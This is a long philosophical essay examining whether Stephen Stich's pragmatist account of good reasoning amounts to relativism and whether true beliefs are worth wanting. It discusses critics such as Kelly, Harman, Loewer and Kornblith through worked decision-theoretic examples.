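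## Whether relativity to goals and environment amounts to relativism

Stich leaves much to the values of the individual, but he judges everyone's reasoning by the same standard, namely whether it is likely to bring about what the relevant person values. Some philosophers have therefore concluded that he is not much of a relativist. Whether they are right depends on which of these varies from person to person: the environment people reason in, the goals they have, or the standard by which we judge their reasoning.

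### Doses of medicine

Suppose doctors prescribe a drug at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A child who weighs 20 kilograms should get 200 milligrams, and a man who weighs 80 should get 800, a dose that might kill the child. The right treatment also depends on surroundings, since chloroquine cures malaria in some places but is nearly useless where the parasites have become resistant to it. Nobody concludes that medicine is relative, because the right treatment varies with differences in bodies and parasites. Two doctors in different countries can each see why the other is right.

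Variation in reasoning that comes from the environment is no more mysterious than variation that comes from goals. A reliabilist who recommends a different method to the victims of a deceiving demon is like a doctor who prescribes a different drug on learning that the local malaria is resistant. Most of Stich's critics could accept this idea if he didn't call it relativism.

The right treatment in medicine also depends on the patient's goals. Two patients with the same illness and pain may need different doses of morphine, because one wants above all to be free of pain and the other wants to be awake when her daughter visits. A good doctor will give the second patient less. But how much pain a dose relieves, and how drowsy it makes the patient, are still plain facts.

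But a doctor takes account of a patient's goals only up to a point. Suppose a healthy cyclist asks for a drug that raises his red blood cell count so that he can win a race. His doctor can agree that the drug works and still refuse to call it treatment, because the aim of medicine is health and the cyclist is not ill. The critics see reasoning similarly. They can allow a person's goals to determine which questions she investigates and for how long, as long as the aim is to find out what is true. Stich doesn't recognise any aim that belongs to reasoning itself, so on his view a request like the cyclist's is as good as any other.

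A further kind of variation is in the standard itself. Two doctors might disagree about what it means for a treatment to work. One counts recoveries. The other follows the ancient theory that health is a balance between four fluids, and thinks bleeding has worked if it has restored the balance, even if the patient dies. Someone who said that bleeding works by one doctor's standard and fails by the other's, and that there is nothing more to say, would be a standard relativist about medicine.

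In Stich's formula, the value of a strategy, V(s, u, e), depends on the person's values u and the environment e. Changing either may change which strategy has the highest value, but we still calculate value in the same way. A standard relativist, by contrast, thinks that people can use different formulas and that none is better than the rest.

Stich thinks people's standards could differ. A review of his *Collected Papers, Volume 2* quotes him on cultural variation in "the evaluative concepts used to assess reasoning". But he does not infer that each culture's concepts are right for its own members.

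### One question for everybody

Maria Baghramian suggested in *Relativism* (2004) that Stich's view is less relativistic than he claims, because his criterion applies universally. Michael Bishop, who has worked with Stich and agrees with much of what he says, wrote in 2009 that Stich is a pluralist about many things but a "methodological monist" about evaluation, because he asks the same question whatever he is evaluating. Labinaz, who discusses both, calls this an "invariant pragmatist criterion".

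They are right that Stich has one criterion, but if that made him an absolutist, hardly anyone would be a relativist, because almost every kind of relativism has a question that applies to everybody. For example, someone who thinks that the customs of each society settle what is rational for its members will ask everybody whether the people around them approve of the way they reason, and the answer will vary from society to society.

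Stich judges reasoning by how well it serves people's goals in their environment, rather than by whether their community accepts it. If a treatment does nothing for patients, the agreement of every doctor in the country doesn't make their reasoning about it good. Stich can say this too, so the absolutists' complaint about relativists who cannot say that a whole community is wrong doesn't apply to him.

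Baghramian and Bishop have shown that Stich is not a standard relativist, but that leaves open whether he has chosen the right standard. Goldman or L. Jonathan Cohen would still object that, on Stich's view, leading to false beliefs counts against a way of reasoning only if those beliefs get in the way of something the person cares about. This follows because Stich asks the same question of everyone, but the question is about their own goals, which differ. Boghossian's joke label, "absolutist relativism", fits the position rather well.

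A critic who accepts relativity to environment but not to goals faces a difficulty, because even people who want only the truth can have different goals. The bold system of reasoning described earlier yields 80 true beliefs and 30 false ones, and the cautious system yields 60 and 10. If a false belief is w times as bad as a true one is good, the bold system scores 80 − 30w and the cautious one 60 − 10w. They tie at 50 when w is 1. A detective collecting leads may not mind errors much. If w is 0.5 for her, the bold system wins by 65 to 55. For a judge about to convict someone, w might be 2, and the cautious system wins by 40 to 20.

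The detective and the judge both care only about getting the facts right. To rank the two systems for everybody, a reliabilist must pick a value of w, and it is hard to see what fact about the world would settle the choice. Goldman declined to say exactly how high a truth ratio should be. In *A pluralistic account of epistemic rationality*, Kopec (2018) defends a position between Goldman's and Stich's. He holds that to be rational in one's beliefs is to be practically rational in pursuit of various epistemic goals. On a view like this, epistemic goals can affect which reasoning is best, but wanting money or friends cannot.

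### Comparing one person with another

Because Labinaz has doubts about comparing people with different goals, he concludes that Stich's criterion, which doesn't tell us which goals are valuable, is too empty for its purpose. He thinks the criterion is general in scope but not universally applicable.

Some comparisons between people are possible. Whether 200 milligrams is a better dose than 800 depends on the patient. But if 200 is right for a child and 800 for a man, we can say that a child taking 200 is on the right dose and a man taking 300 is not. In the same way, we can say that one mushroom gatherer is using the best strategy she feasibly could and another is not, even if only one of them fears poison.

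The objection is much stronger when several people have to share a strategy. Suppose a school has time to teach its 30 pupils only one of two ways of judging health news. For 20 of them, given what they value, method A is worth 3 and method B is worth 1. For the other 10, A is worth 1 and B is worth 8. Two thirds of the pupils would be better off with A, but the total value is 70 for A and 100 for B.

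Stich's criterion concerns one person's values at a time, so it does not tell the school whether to go by the majority or by the total. To use the total, the school would also have to assume that a gain of 1 means the same to every pupil. This problem is familiar to anyone who makes decisions for a group, and Stich could borrow whatever solution turns out to be best. It is still awkward for him, because he said he was interested in how to educate children and reform intellectual institutions, and those decisions are nearly always made for groups.

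A reliabilist who counts true beliefs without asking what they are worth to each pupil still faces the problem. Pupils who learn the same method will reach the truth about different things, and the school will have to decide whether some truths matter more than others.

### Does anything go?

Edward Stein, in *Without Good Reason* (1996), describes a "relativist picture of rationality" on which what counts as rational could differ from person to person. If Stich holds this view, the charge goes, it leads to nihilism. We would have no independent standard for judging anyone's reasoning and would have to give up distinguishing good reasoning from bad.

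Even if the best way to reason depends on a person's goals and environment, it doesn't follow that all ways of reasoning are equally good. The right shoe size can differ from person to person, but most of the shoes in any shop will not fit you. Stich answers the charge by pointing to reliabilism, which he counts as a form of relativism and which sets an extremely demanding standard. For a given person in a given setting, a reliabilist will typically rank one system of reasoning above another.

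Stich gives the answer on behalf of reliabilists, but it also works for his own pragmatism in the cases of the craps player and the mushroom gatherer. The gatherer's two strategies are equally good only if the harm of being poisoned has one exact value. People usually care about many things, and their reasoning affects most of them, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if two quite different strategies served someone equally well. Labinaz also thinks the charge of nihilism is too extreme.

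A better version of the charge is that, on Stich's view, any strategy for forming beliefs could be the best one for someone. We can imagine a man whose only goal is to form his beliefs by adopting those of the last person he spoke to, and for him that strategy would be best. We can construct a similar case for any other strategy, so although Stich can say that most strategies are bad for you, he cannot name one that would be bad for every possible person. He had more or less admitted this already in the case of people who prize rationality for its own sake.

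An absolutist will say that the imagined man reasons terribly, even if he enjoys it. Stich can reply that nobody like this man exists, and that an account of reasoning should help real people. But some real people are not very different from him. The reply is also less satisfying if we want to know what is wrong with the man's reasoning, though it is reasonable if we want advice.

### A man who wants to belong

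Suppose a man belongs to a small religious community whose founder is said to have healed the sick by touch. The founder healed no one, and letters in the county archive show that he paid people to pretend. The man has heard about the letters, but he treats every report against the founder as a test of his faith, so the letters only make him more devout. All his friends and relatives belong to the community, which expels anyone who doubts, and he values belonging to it above all else. Does he reason well?

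Suppose that belonging is worth roughly 100 to him, and that if he gave outsiders' reports their ordinary weight, there would be a 60 per cent chance that he would lose his faith and his place. He would then lose 60 on average. Unless his rule about outsiders harms him by more than that in other ways, Stich has to say that it is the better rule for him. Goldman would say that he reasons badly, and most people who heard the story would probably agree.

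A pragmatist can still criticise a good deal here, starting with the man's methods. If he distrusts outsiders about everything, he will ignore doctors too. Suppose the untreated illness does him 20 units of harm. He might be able to distrust outsiders about the founder but trust them about infections, which would reduce the harm to 5 without risking his place in the group. If he could do that, he is reasoning badly now, even though the better rule would leave his creed unchanged.

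It also matters why he wants to belong. He might say that the community is the only way to salvation. In that case he values belonging as a means, and it is worth what he thinks it is only if the creed is true. If the creed is false, his rule keeps him from finding out that he is giving his life to something that cannot bring him what he wants. This criticism probably applies to many believers, since people don't usually say that they would be just as happy to belong if the creed were made up. Those who would be, because they love the singing and the company, may not need to believe unless the others insist on it.

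The pragmatist can also criticise the man's goals. Solomon complains that Stich does not discuss which goals are appropriate, and suggests that he may agree with Hume that reason cannot set human ends. She points out that there are real debates about ends that epistemologists should join, such as the one over the proper ends of scientific inquiry. But Stich's criterion still allows him to condemn a goal on moral grounds. If the community existed to drive a neighbouring family off their land, he could call its aims wicked, just as we can condemn a forger while admitting that he is good at forgery. He would then be criticising what the man wants, not how he reasons, and there is nothing wicked about wanting to belong.

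Other people's interests may count too. Suppose the man's daughter has pneumonia and he must decide whether to take her to hospital. If a court is considering whether to leave the decision to him, its purpose is to protect the girl, so her interests are the relevant ones under Stich's criterion, and by that test his reasoning is terrible. It may well be terrible by his own values too. According to Solomon, Stich thinks we are probably "biologically predisposed to value" the welfare of our children for its own sake, and few parents would knowingly give up a child's life to keep their friends. If the man does not care about the girl, the pragmatist can tell the court to step in. The pragmatist can also tell the man that he ought to care, but that is a moral criticism and doesn't show that he is reasoning badly for his own purposes.

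That still leaves the believer whose creed hurts nobody, who would want to belong even if the creed were false, and who could not keep his place by following any less drastic rule. Stich has to say that this man reasons as well as he could. Stich can add that the creed is false and that the letters are strong evidence against it, because neither fact depends on anybody's goals. But he will not conclude that the man should change the way he thinks. Stich's critics probably find this case the hardest to accept.

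### Why Stich is not more tolerant

Stich's exchange with the epistemologist Ernest Sosa suggests that being so accommodating about the believer does not make him easygoing about other people's standards in general. Stich and his colleagues had argued that people from different cultures may have different concepts of knowledge, and that we would then need some reason to prefer one to the others. Sosa was baffled, because he thought we could value what each concept picks out, just as a person can value owning both river banks and money banks. He also saw no conflict between one person rating cars by economy and another rating them by speed.

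In *Replies to Critics*, Stich found Sosa's bafflement puzzling. He pointed out that someone who would like both a river bank and a money bank may be able to afford only one. Similarly, a person will sometimes have to choose between a belief that counts as knowledge by one group's concept and a belief that counts as knowledge by another's. He thought the conflict was even clearer with rules that permit or forbid beliefs. Some philosophers hold that, other things being equal, we ought to believe something if the belief would amount to knowledge. If two groups mean different things by "knowledge", there will be beliefs that we ought to hold on one reading of this rule but not on the other, and valuing both concepts does not tell us whether to hold them.

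Stich then applied Sosa's argument to morality. He imagined a man from the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, who judges it morally permissible to kill men of other tribes and enslave their children. On some theories of concepts, this man and Stich have different concepts of what is permissible. Sosa would presumably have to say that they are not in conflict, and he might even ask why we shouldn't learn to value both kinds of permissibility. Stich thought something had obviously gone very wrong.

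This disagreement stemmed from a larger one about what epistemology is for. As Stich understood him, Sosa wants to describe the nature and extent of knowledge, not to tell people how to revise their beliefs. Stich thinks that describing what various groups call "knowledge", without saying which of these things is worth pursuing, is closer to ethnography. He wants epistemologists to tell people which ways of inquiring are good and which are bad, so a list of rival standards doesn't satisfy him.

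Sosa seems right that the two concepts do not contradict each other, any more than "fast" contradicts "cheap to run", but Stich is right that a buyer with enough money for only one car still has to choose. The car example also suits Stich's view better than he acknowledges, because a commuter and a racing driver can each buy the right car and have no reason to disagree. Stich insists on asking which standard a person should follow, but he lets the answer depend on what the person values.

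The comparison with morality is more awkward for Stich, who would hardly say that killing is permissible for a man who values conquest, yet says that a way of reasoning is good for anyone whose values it serves. One defence of treating the two cases differently is that moral rules concern what we do to other people, whose interests matter whether or not the killer cares about them, while a way of reasoning may affect only the reasoner. That defence fails for the father with a sick daughter, because his reasoning puts her in danger. When reasoning endangers other people, Stich needs a moral view as well as his pragmatism, and he can't derive it from the father's own values.

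### Evidence for people who do not care

Stich's account of good reasoning leaves something out if evidence gives the contented believer a reason to change his mind, whatever he wants. Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that evidence does give people such reasons. He was arguing against epistemic instrumentalism, the view that reasons to follow standards of reasoning come from the goals those standards serve. W. V. Quine seems to have held a view like this. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (Brössel, Eder and Huber 2013) quotes a passage in which he called normative epistemology "the technology of truth-seeking" and a branch of engineering.

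Selim Berker's seminar handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) sets out Kelly's distinction between epistemic and instrumental rationality. A person shows epistemic rationality in believing what her evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable, and instrumental rationality in taking the means to her ends. Kelly denied that epistemic rationality is a special case of instrumental rationality.

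Kelly's main example is whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. Kelly did not care, and had no goal, "cognitive or otherwise", that a true belief about it would help him achieve. But if he came across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have a strong reason to believe it, the same reason he would have if he had gone looking for the evidence. If reasons for belief came from our goals, he would have no reason to believe it.

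Lockard (2013), in *Epistemic instrumentalism*, broadly agrees with Kelly but thinks he fails to distinguish two kinds of instrumentalist. Intellectualists judge rules for forming beliefs only by whether they promote epistemic ends, such as believing truths, while pragmatists allow other ends as well. Stich is a pragmatist, but Kelly's example seems to apply to him too, since Kelly says the belief would serve no goal of his own, epistemic or otherwise.

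Stich can answer that he evaluates strategies, while Kelly's example is about a single belief. Most of us believe good evidence without first asking whether the subject matters to us. This habit takes very little effort, and checking every topic for relevance would be a nuisance. So the belief about Russell's left hand can come from a strategy that serves Kelly well, even if the belief itself is of no use to him. But this gives Kelly a reason to have the habit, and he was asking about a reason for the belief. It also doesn't help with the contented believer, who would be worse off with the habit.

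*Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference* (Müller and Díaz) brings together several instrumentalist replies to Kelly. Christopher Cowie (2014) and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen (2018) hold that the aims that matter are those a person ought to have, even if she does not have them. Steglich-Petersen adds that evidence alone only makes a belief permissible. A person has a reason to hold the belief if she also has a practical reason to find out about the matter. Someone about to use a chemical kit on his lawn, for instance, has a practical reason to learn whether it harms the environment. If he has evidence that it does, he should believe it, even if he would rather not know. Steglich-Petersen accepts that it would not be seriously wrong to ignore the evidence about a matter of no importance, such as Russell's left hand.

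This reply is attractive, but Stich cannot use it, because he starts from what people in fact value. It also raises the question of what determines which aims people ought to have. If everyone ought to aim at the truth about everything, the view is hard to tell apart from absolutism. Steglich-Petersen avoids this by appealing to practical reasons, but then the contented believer may have no reason to find out about his founder.

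Michelle Dyke (2020) argues that the relevant aims belong to groups. A community adopts standards for forming beliefs in order to achieve its own aims, and its members can then have reasons to follow those standards whatever they want individually. Kelly would have a reason to believe the evidence about Russell because he belongs to a community that wants its members to believe what the evidence supports. Unlike peer approval in Rorty's account, the group's standards can be bad if they fail to promote its aims. But people belong to many groups. The believer's community wants its members to keep the faith, and if his reasons come from that group, they favour ignoring the letters. Dyke can say that only a group's epistemic aims create epistemic reasons, but she would then need to explain why those aims should prevail over his community's other aims when he decides how to think.

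Hilary Kornblith and Mark Schroeder both argue that true beliefs are useful whatever one's goals are. Kornblith gives the example of choosing between two toasters. To find out which would serve our interests, whatever they are, we have to work out the consequences of buying each, and for that we need true beliefs. In Schroeder's example, Mary wants new shoes. A mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead her to further mistakes that eventually make the shoes harder to get. So for any proposition, her wish for shoes gives her a reason to believe it only if it is true.

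Kornblith's argument gives a good reason to have a mind that generally gets things right, but a shopper can manage well without a view on whether Russell was left-handed. Schroeder's argument covers every belief but supplies an extremely weak reason for most of them. The chance that a mistake about Jupiter will keep Mary from getting a pair of shoes is tiny, whereas Kelly says that his reason to believe what the evidence supports about Russell is just as strong as it would be if he cared. Schroeder would have to explain why such a weak reason seems so strong.

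Adam Leite separates what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe, a reply that Brössel, Eder and Huber also describe. On this view, an instrumentalist can agree that the evidence supports the claim that Russell was left-handed, even for someone who does not care whether he was. Whether that person ought to believe it is a separate question, and the answer may depend on their goals. Stich can therefore say that the letters support, for everybody, the conclusion that the founder was a fraud, without saying that the believer ought to accept it. Kelly would answer that having strong evidence for a claim just is having a strong reason to believe it. The two sides seem to be appealing to different intuitions about what a reason is.

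More than twenty years after Kelly's article, Müller and Díaz asked members of the public for their intuitions. They recruited 189 people in the United States for one study and 301 for another, and gave each person one of three stories. In one story, Nancy has no desire to know the official beverage of Delaware, but a very reliable friend grabs her by the shoulders and tells her that it is milk. Participants first said whether they accepted the details that Kelly's argument needs. About 58 per cent in each study rejected at least one, and more than a third thought that the woman in the story preferred a true belief on the subject to a false one, despite her lack of interest. If these participants are right, people who are wholly indifferent to the truth about something are rarer than Kelly assumed.

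The participants who accepted that the woman had good information and no interest or preference in the matter mostly agreed with Kelly. When asked whether she ought to believe what she had heard, they answered about 5.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. Müller and Díaz also compared these answers with participants' agreement with several explanations. Participants who thought she ought to believe it also tended to think she should have, or develop, a preference for believing in line with the available information. In both studies, this was the only explanation that predicted the answers when Müller and Díaz controlled for the others. They take this to support the reply that Cowie and Steglich-Petersen give.

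The support is modest, since the three explanations tested in the second study accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way. Someone who already thinks that Nancy ought to believe her friend will naturally think that she should prefer to follow her information, and need not think that the preference explains the duty. Participants also agreed, on average, that it is a fact and not a matter of preference that she ought to believe in line with the information, which is close to what Kelly would say.

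Stich would want to know how many other groups share the intuition. He is scathing about philosophers who rely on a show of hands among their own students, and a survey by Müller and Díaz is a great improvement on that, although all their participants lived in one country. But even if everybody shared an intuition, he would still want to know where it came from before he relied on it. An instrumentalist could suggest that this one arose because following the evidence usually helps people achieve their goals. People who learned to follow it without asking what they would gain might well come to feel that they ought to do so even when they would gain nothing. If that is how we acquired the intuition, we would have it whether or not Kelly was right.

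## Whether there is reason to want true beliefs

Anyone who thinks that following the evidence usually helps people achieve their goals assumes that true beliefs are useful. Goldman's reliabilism gives truth an even larger role. Stich argued in *The Fragmentation of Reason* that most of us, once we understand what a true belief is, will see no reason to want true beliefs, either for their own sake or as a means to other things. He later remarked that most commentators refused to take this argument seriously.

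### Truth as one pairing among many

Stich gives a short version of the argument in his précis of the book. One can set it out in seven steps.

1. Each particular belief is a particular state of somebody's brain.
2. Most brain states are neither true nor false. Beliefs are, because we have an intuitively natural way of pairing each of them with a condition in the world. This pairing is the interpretation function, and a belief is true if its condition holds.
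3. Our function relies on causal chains that connect the parts of a belief to things outside the head. One part of the belief that Stich would express by saying "Thales drank water" connects in this way to a certain ancient sage, and another part to H₂O. So the belief is true if and only if that man drank H₂O.
4. A function is only a way of matching one set of things with another, and there are many ways to do it. A different function might match the last part of the same belief with anything that is either H₂O or XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemistry. On that function the belief is TRUE* if and only if Thales drank H₂O or XYZ.
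5. There is nothing special about our function among all these alternatives. We have it largely because of cultural and historical accident.
6. Most people who see this will find nothing intrinsically valuable in having true beliefs rather than TRUE* ones.
7. True beliefs are not the most useful ones either, since there are bound to be alternatives that would serve us better.

Stich supports the fifth step by pointing out how little the causal chains have in common. A father's thoughts about his daughter connect to her through years of living with her, while his thoughts about Socrates connect to Socrates through centuries of books. *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (Wrenn, 2010) quotes Stich as saying that only commonsense intuition ties such chains together.

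The genie who offered us more justified beliefs now offers to change how we form beliefs so that we end up with more true ones and fewer false ones. Imagining a genie lets us set aside how hard it is to change people's minds in practice and consider only whether we would want the change. Stich thinks most of us would not find this offer especially tempting once we saw it clearly, because the genie is promising only more brain states that one particular function matches with facts, and he could just as easily use another function.

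How persuasive this is depends on the other interpretation function. Every true belief about what Thales drank is also TRUE*, and such a belief can be TRUE* without being true only if some XYZ exists, so hardly anyone would mind which kind they had. But suppose that a woman's son is missing after a shipwreck, and that the function matches the state she would express by saying "My son is alive" with the condition that somebody's son is alive. If the genie made her beliefs TRUE* in this sense, she would be in that state whatever had happened to her son, and would keep setting a place for him at the table. She would surely refuse the offer, because she wants to believe that he is alive only if he is.

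Stich could answer that the mother cares about her son and not about truth in general, and that few people feel this way about Thales. That seems right, but the sixth step is a prediction about how people will react to learning what truth is, and in her case it looks wrong. In a passage that Labinaz quotes, Stich calls people who value true belief for itself "profoundly conservative", because they let tradition settle their values without examining it. But the mother could examine that tradition thoroughly and still want to know about her son.

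### Harman's two objections

Gilbert Harman objected in the 1991 symposium that Stich had attacked only one notion of truth. As Stich reports the distinction, the "transcendent" notion applies to other people's beliefs as well as one's own, so it needs an interpretation function. The "immanent" notion applies only within one's own language of thought. A woman who calls her own belief that snow is white true in this sense is saying only that snow is white, and her claim doesn't involve causal chains. The mother seems to want her beliefs to be true in the immanent sense.

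Stich replied that anyone who valued only immanent truth would have a reason not to learn anything new. A scientist says that hydrogen has a valence of +1, which is a claim about how its atoms combine with others. A schoolboy who lacks the concept of valence can't say what would make this claim immanently true. The genie offers to give him the concepts and beliefs of leading scientists, and the boy turns him down, because none of those beliefs could be true in the only sense he cares about. Stich calls people like the boy epistemic reactionaries. He calls people who value transcendent truth merely epistemic conservatives, because our interpretation function does not cover minds that store information very differently from ours, and some of those minds might work much better.

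But the boy's conclusion is strange, because he presumably wants not to be wrong about whatever he comes to think about, and once he has learned some chemistry he will be able to call the claim about hydrogen true as easily as he now does the claim about snow. *Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition* (Miščević 1995) defends the similar idea that the various notions of truth don't compete, because they all stand for one goal, that of believing and saying "p" only if p. Stich can point out that a wish about beliefs the boy cannot yet formulate goes beyond his present language, and so seems to need the transcendent notion. That is a fair point about how to state the wish, but it gives the boy no reason to refuse to learn chemistry.

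Harman also objected that Stich's argument could be turned into one against caring whether our desires come true, but he left the details as an exercise for the reader. Stich admitted that the objection had worried him for a long time and that he failed every time he tried the exercise. The genie he had in mind changes our minds rather than changing the world to give us more of what we want. The parallel offer would therefore be to alter our desires until the world, much as it is, satisfied more of them. Stich compares this to Stoicism and says that most people aren't even tempted by it and need little persuading to turn it down, whereas it takes a lot of work to talk them out of wanting true beliefs.

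Stich's argument can also be applied to desires. A desire is a brain state too, and it comes true when the condition our function matches with it holds. A different function would match it with a different condition, so a thirsty woman's desire for water might come TRUE* if somebody gave her XYZ. If our function is an accident, why should she want her desires to come true rather than TRUE*? Stich needs an answer because his criterion ranks ways of reasoning by whether they bring about what people value, which requires a fact about what they value. He could say that the woman simply wants water and has no opinion about functions. But the mother can say the same about wanting to know whether her son is alive, so if this reply protects desires from the argument, it seems to protect beliefs too.

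### Close rivals and distant ones

William Lycan agreed with Stich that truth, compared with its close cousins, is "of dubious philosophical interest", but suggested that we might keep it for the same reason Americans keep driving on the right. Which side people drive on doesn't matter as long as they all use the same one. In his view, truth does various jobs for us when we communicate, and switching to another notion would take a lot of effort. Stich doubted that we use the notion much in communicating. He also thought the comparison was misleading, because a country has only two sides of the road to choose from and must change all at once, as Sweden did in 1967, whereas we could adjust our notion of truth gradually until it served us better.

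Solomon thinks that even if there are several acceptable notions of truth, it doesn't follow that we should stop caring about truth. We would only have to give up the idea that a single set of sentences is the true one. In her view, Stich shows at most that an occasional true sentence would count as false on a rival notion. She also points out that he allows scientists to aim at discovering important truths of nature, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that truth is not worth aiming at.

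She is right about rivals like the one in the Thales example, but others can differ from truth to any degree. Wrenn constructs them by taking any collection of beliefs, matching each belief in it with the condition that 1 + 1 = 2, and matching every other belief with the condition that 1 + 1 = 3. All the beliefs in the collection, and no others, are then TRUE*, even if the collection contains only serious mistakes.

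So the number of rivals to truth proves very little. Choosing one close to truth would make hardly any difference, and nobody has a reason to want most of the distant ones. Stich needs a rival that differs from truth and is better for people, and his best-known example involves a plane crash.

### Harry's flight

In Stich's example, Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45 in the morning. He gets to the airport on time, boards the plane and dies when it crashes. If he had thought that it left at 8:45, he would have missed it and lived. Moore's man with the slow watch was saved by a similar false belief, but Stich adds a rival notion of truth. Stich considers a function that assigns truth conditions to beliefs as ours does, except that it swaps the conditions for the beliefs that the flight leaves at 7:45 and at 8:45. Beliefs that are true under this function are TRUE*. Nearly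 all TRUE* beliefs are also true, but Harry would have been better off with TRUE* ones. Stich concludes that defenders of truth have to show that true beliefs are more useful than both false beliefs and TRUE* ones, however we define TRUE*, and he thinks that this will not be easy.

Labinaz objects that a false belief would have saved Harry only by accident, and that Stich never explains TRUE* beliefs in enough detail for anyone to pursue them. The swapped function answers the second objection in Harry's case, but nobody could have known before the crash to use it. Wrenn adds that a better rival would not make truth useless, just as a moped can be a pretty good way of getting to work even if there are more reliable ones.

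In *The Value of Truth*, Loewer (1993) explains why Harry's bad luck matters so little. Suppose you win $1,000 if a card drawn at random is not an ace, and lose $1,000 if it is. This is a good bet even if an ace turns up. Loewer thinks Harry's true belief was similarly likely to get him what he wanted, although it happened not to.

In Loewer's version, Harry thinks it equally likely that his flight leaves at eight or at nine, and that there is one chance in fifty that the eight o'clock plane will crash. He has to leave home at seven to catch the earlier flight. Leaving at seven is worth 10 to him, or 0 if he takes the plane that crashes. Leaving at eight is worth 11 if his flight is at nine, but 8 if it was at eight and he has missed it. He can leave without checking the time, look at an accurate timetable, or look at one that, unknown to him, swaps the two times.

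| What Harry does | Value if the flight is at eight | Value if the flight is at nine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at seven without checking | 9.8 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Follows an accurate timetable | 9.8 | 11 | 10.4 |
| Follows the swapped timetable | 8 | 10 | 9.0 |

Loewer's calculation is an instance of a general result in decision theory. Let e stand for each thing Harry might find out, d for each thing he might do, and U for the value he can expect. Then the value of finding out is

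Σₑ P(e) × max_d U(d | e) − max_d U(d)

Harry's expected value is 10.4 if he finds out and then does whatever looks best, and 9.9 if he acts straight away, a difference of 0.5. If finding out costs nothing, the difference can never be negative for someone whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and who always chooses the action with the highest expected value. At worst, what she learns will not change what she does. Loewer concludes that it is rational for such a person to seek true beliefs, rather than any comparable rival to them, on questions that bear on her decisions.

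He has to assume that Harry doesn't know about the swap. If Harry knew, he would read "nine" as "eight" and arrive at the truth. Haack made a similar point about the suspicious mushroom gatherer, who can hardly go on believing the results of her strategy if she knows how often it is wrong.

Loewer admits that Harry's belief could have a more useful property than truth, that of leading him to do what is in fact best. But Harry can seek beliefs with that property only by finding out whether the eight o'clock plane will crash. If he learns that it will, he has no use for a mistake about the timetable, because that true belief would save him just as well.

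Loewer states two limits on the result. It applies only to questions that matter for some decision, so it gives nobody a reason to learn whether Russell was left-handed. It also concerns what is rational given a person's own estimates, which may be badly wrong. Suppose Harry had felt fairly sure his flight was at nine and would have left at eight if he hadn't checked. If the flight was really at eight and the plane was almost certain to crash, looking up the time would have been a terrible idea, even though it was rational. Loewer argues from ordinary experience that we are seldom in that position. People who look up train times catch more trains, and doctors who run tests before treating patients get better results.

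He also has a good answer to the complaint that truth is too arbitrary to be worth much. What counts as money depends on people's attitudes, and money is not a natural kind, but nobody concludes that it has no value.

### Toasters and mushrooms

In *Epistemic Normativity*, Kornblith (1993) uses his example of the two toasters against Stich. If we need true beliefs to choose well between them, whatever our interests are, then a way of reasoning that sacrifices truth will serve those interests badly. Suppose we care only about happiness and follow Stich's advice by adopting a way of reasoning that promotes happiness instead of truth. Kornblith says we will then believe whatever we would be happiest to believe about the toasters, and may well buy the wrong one. We would be just as bad at judging whether our new way of reasoning was making us happy. He concludes that we should keep most of our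 values out of the evaluation of reasoning and give truth the leading role, though it need not be the only consideration, because a perfectly accurate answer that comes too late is of little use.

This does less damage to Stich than Kornblith thinks. Stich tells us to use the strategy most likely to bring about what we value, not to believe whatever is pleasant. Someone who keeps buying toasters that burn the bread is doing badly by that test. Kornblith assumes that the strategies Stich favors would produce mostly false beliefs, because he thinks Stich's view would otherwise be uninteresting. But the view would still be interesting if the best strategies departed from the truth only now and then, as the religious believer does when he ignores the letters about his founder. Kornblith's argument does show that such departures must be exceptions, and that we need accurate beliefs to tell which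 ones are worth making.

Kornblith remarks in a note that accurate probabilities would do instead of true beliefs, and that this complication will not help Stich. The mushroom gatherer's case can show why. Suppose she sorts her 100 mushrooms by how suspicious they look. Fifty show no sign of poison, and none is poisonous. Thirty-nine show a weak sign, and 2 are poisonous. Eleven show a strong sign, and 8 are poisonous. Strategy A leads her to believe that the 11 with a strong sign are poisonous and the rest are safe. Strategy B leads her to believe that all 50 with any sign are poisonous. She could instead believe, accurately, that the chance of poison is zero in the first group, about 5 per cent in the second and about 73 per cent in the third.

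She then eats a group of mushrooms if eating them is worth more than leaving them. As before, eating a safe mushroom is worth 1 and eating a poisonous one is worth −c.

| Group | Safe | Poisonous | Value of eating them if c = 100 | Value of eating them if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Weak sign | 37 | 2 | −163 | 27 |
| Strong sign | 3 | 8 | −797 | −37 |

If the poison is dangerous, with c at 100, she eats only the first group and scores 50, as she would with B. If it gives her only a mild stomach ache, with c at 5, she eats the first two groups and scores 77, as she would with A. In both cases she matches the better of A and B without any false beliefs. If the poison were so mild that c was 0.1, she would do better than with either, because she would eat everything and score 89, while A would give her 86.8.

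A guidebook that listed these three probabilities would suit both timid and reckless gatherers, while one that only marked each mushroom "safe" or "poisonous" would have to favor one group. So the objection that the example confuses believing with deciding is right about anyone who has a guidebook that lists the probabilities and can use it.

But to have accurate probabilities, the gatherer has to learn to recognize three groups instead of two and remember the odds for each. If she is always terrified of poison, B gives her the same 50 for less trouble. The probabilities help her if her needs vary. Suppose that on half her trips she picks for herself, with c at 5, and on the other half for her frail father, with c at 100, and that she can learn only one method. A gives her an average of −18, B gives her 50, and the probabilities give her 63.5. They are worth learning if the extra effort lowers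 her average by less than 13.5 a trip. On most subjects few of us keep track of the odds, so Stich's appeal to what is feasible still has force.

The TRUE* argument also survives, and Kornblith openly sets it aside. A probability is always the probability of something, and a different function would make it the probability of something else. A function could suit the gatherer better than ours by matching "poisonous" with whatever would make her ill, including a species that is harmless to everybody else. But she can get the same benefit by asking whether a mushroom would make her ill and finding the true answer. Harry likewise needed the truth about the crash, not a better kind of belief about the timetable. Perhaps whenever a rival to truth serves people better, it gives them what the truth about some other question would have given them. That would explain why the rivals seem unappealing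 in practice.

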